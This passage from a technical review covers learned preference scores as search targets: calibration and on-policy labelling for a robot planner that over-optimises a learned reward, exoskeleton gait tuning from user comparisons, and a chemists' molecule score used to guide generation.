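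With human labels and the same penalty, the robot opened the drawer in only one of 10 runs, and the penalty did not help on the plate task. The scorer's estimate for the robot's actual movements fell in those settings. Bakshi and Bose suggest that the planner kept choosing plans that scored well by chance and then scored worse at the next step. The networks gave these plans similar scores, so the penalty was small.

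### Calibrating on the planner's own proposals

Since the planner needs the size of the error among its own proposals, Bakshi and Bose measured it there. They took 100 pairs of proposals, ranked each pair by true return, and calculated the share c that the scorer put in the same order. If score and true return are jointly Gaussian with correlation ρ, that share is ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π on average. This gives the estimate

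ρ̂ = sin(π(c − ½)).

The planner then sets sd(e) to sd(r)√(1 − ρ̂²) at every step and uses the worst-case-optimal weights. If c is 0.7, for example, ρ̂ is 0.59 and sd(e) is 0.81 times sd(r). If c is 0.5 or less, the planner doesn't search. With 100 pairs and a c of 0.7, ρ̂ is a fairly rough estimate, with a standard error of about 0.12.

Bakshi and Bose call this the safest remedy they tested. With 500 simulated labels, it succeeded in all 50 runs on each task and kept 94% of the cloned policy's return on the drawer and 86% on the plate. When the scorer was fitted to human labels, the rule correctly prevented search every time.

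Calibrated search was safer, but in the table's five settings it beat the cloned policy only on Hopper. On the window task, where hard search helps, calibrated search lost some of the gain because it was more cautious. On the arm tasks in the table, running the cloned policy and ignoring the score would have worked better.

The guarantee also covers only part of what happens over a whole run. Compared with the cloned policy, the robot's total return changes by the sum, over all steps, of

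selection gain − cost of the noise + effect of averaging the plans + horizon gap.

The bound covers only the selection gain, not the horizon gap, which is the difference between an action's effect over the whole run and its effect within the planner's 20 steps. On the drawer task, selection in hard search changed return by a total of −151 with 500 simulated labels and −373 with human labels, compared with +632 with the true reward. On the plate task, selection still increased return. The loss there came from the horizon gap, so even a perfect estimate of sd(e) would not have removed it.

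A real robot has no true returns to rank the 100 pairs by, so a person must rank them. When one author ranked them for a scorer trained on the same author's labels, the rule relied too heavily on the scorer, and the drawer opened in 5 of 10 runs. With the other author's rankings, the planner barely searched and the drawer opened every time. Both people had called about 70% of these pairs ties, and the scorer looked better than it was because only the clearest pairs remained. After a correction for the ties, the drawer also opened in all 10 runs with the first author's rankings.

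Calibration cannot detect a mistake that the labeller shares with the scorer. Random, independent errors by the labeller only lower c and make the planner more cautious. A second person is therefore a better choice for this check than the person who supplied the labels.

### Labelling what the planner proposes

The most effective remedy was to collect labels on pairs produced by the search itself. Bakshi and Bose trained a drawer scorer on 250 simulated labels, ran the planner with it, and collected another 250 labels on pairs from those runs. Hard search then reached a return of 834, compared with 504 when all 500 labels came from the original data. Adding the penalty for disagreement raised the return to 975, better than the cloned policy and about the same as with 2,000 ordinary labels. This fits the formula for the number of labels, because the new pairs reduce C_q.

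While labels are still arriving, a planner may have reason to seek out uncertainty instead of avoiding it. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus for uncertainty about the reward, the robot's physics and the long-term value of a position. Once the label budget runs out, the planner stops and a learned policy takes over. On ten simulated robot-arm tasks, the average success rate during training was 76.1%, compared with 62.6% for a version without any uncertainty bonus.

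The bonus for uncertainty about the reward contributed little to that gain. Removing it alone gave 75.5%, a change well within the variation between runs. Removing the bonus for uncertain physics gave 69.8%, and removing the rule that chose promising, uncertain pairs for labelling gave 69.3%. The labels came from the true reward and the uncertainty from ensembles, so the study does not test how a bonus works with errors in human labels or with Laplace uncertainty estimates.

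Bakshi and Bose also built an optimistic planner inspired by *UBP2* but gave it a fixed set of labels. On the plate task, its return was 68 and it had no successes. It did almost as badly without the optimism bonus, so the poor result came mostly from its stronger search.

### Searches that ask the user at every step

Work on exoskeletons, powered frames that help people walk, comes closest to the full method with real users. In *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020) combined a Gaussian-process score with logistic labels, a Laplace posterior and Thompson sampling. They had first tried Gaussian label noise and found the logistic curve worked better.

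The search covered six settings, including step length and step duration. In each round, the program chose a random line through the best gait so far. It then drew one scoring function from the posterior and picked the gait with the highest score from those on the line and those already tried. The user walked with this gait and compared it with the previous one. Users could also suggest a change, such as a longer step, which counted as a further comparison.

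Six people without walking impairments each tried 30 gaits. Each then compared four random gaits with the one that had the highest posterior mean, without being told that the search had ended. They preferred the chosen gait in 20 of the 24 comparisons. Four people preferred it every time, one three times out of four, and one only once. An earlier version with three people, in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (2019), learned preferences over step length that matched each person's blind ranking.

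Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, used an uncertainty bonus instead of random draws. Five people tuned six settings of a hip exoskeleton with 20 comparisons per run, and they preferred the final settings to random ones 90.7% of the time. The bonus was meant to shrink during the search, but with the published parameters its multiplier falls by only about 10% over 20 rounds, so the search kept exploring almost as much at the end as at the start.

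Liu and colleagues entered each tie as two opposite votes. This gives a tie twice the weight it has under the half-win method, so it reduces the model's uncertainty about as much as two decided comparisons between equally good settings. If people call a tie because they cannot feel a real difference, the model becomes confident too quickly that there is none.

These searches succeeded with a few dozen comparisons, while the drawer planner failed with 300. One likely reason is that the user tried nearly every setting the program chose, so the next label could correct a score that was too high. The exoskeleton searches also had only six numbers to choose within safe limits, whereas the planner chose a sequence of 20 actions at every step. And the searches were compared with random settings, which are much easier to beat than the planner's baseline, a cloned policy that already opens the drawer.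 None of the user trials compared the Laplace draws or bonuses with a search that used only the mean, so they don't show how much the uncertainty helped.

### The chemists' score as a search target

The search for new molecules with the Novartis score began after the labelling had ended, unlike the searches with the exoskeleton scores. Choung and colleagues first checked whether the score merely duplicated standard computed properties of molecules. Its correlation with these properties never exceeded about 0.4. The highest correlation was with QED, a widely used formula for how much a molecule resembles a drug.

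The score was also much better than QED at separating approved drugs from molecules that a computer had built by systematically combining atoms. Part of this advantage came from the approved drugs being larger on average. Among very small molecules, neither measure identified the approved drugs much better than chance.

A neural network generated molecules, and a hill-climbing procedure repeatedly adjusted it to produce ones with better scores. Choung and colleagues generated 500 molecules with good scores and 500 with bad scores, then looked through examples. Those with good scores had sensible ring systems and familiar chemical groups, while those with bad scores had long flexible chains and reactive groups. The team did not ask the chemists to compare the results blind with molecules from an unguided generator.

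As mentioned in the first section, this search became unreliable at scores of about 9 in either direction. Under the logistic model, a lead of 9 means odds of about 8,100 to 1, which is hard to believe when chemists sometimes reversed their own choices on repeated pairs. Choung and colleagues applied only a very weak penalty to large scores, so separation, the problem that arises when an item wins ten comparisons out of ten, may have exaggerated the differences between scores.

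In an early round, chemists complained about "plague vs. cholera" pairs, in which both molecules contained groups known to be toxic or otherwise unsuitable. Choung and colleagues then filtered such molecules out of the pool. This made the questions more useful, but it left the main rounds with no comparisons from which the score could learn to penalize those groups. A generator can still produce molecules that contain them, so its output needs the same filter before scoring.

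Later projects have used the score in place of the chemists. Kristiadi and colleagues treated it as a simulated expert, and *E-GuARD* used it to choose generated molecules to train a model that detects compounds likely to disrupt laboratory tests. Before the score is used in a new search, chemists could compare 100 pairs of molecules from that search's generator. If the score agreed with them on about 74 pairs, the standard error would be between four and five percentage points, small enough to tell a useful score from guessing.
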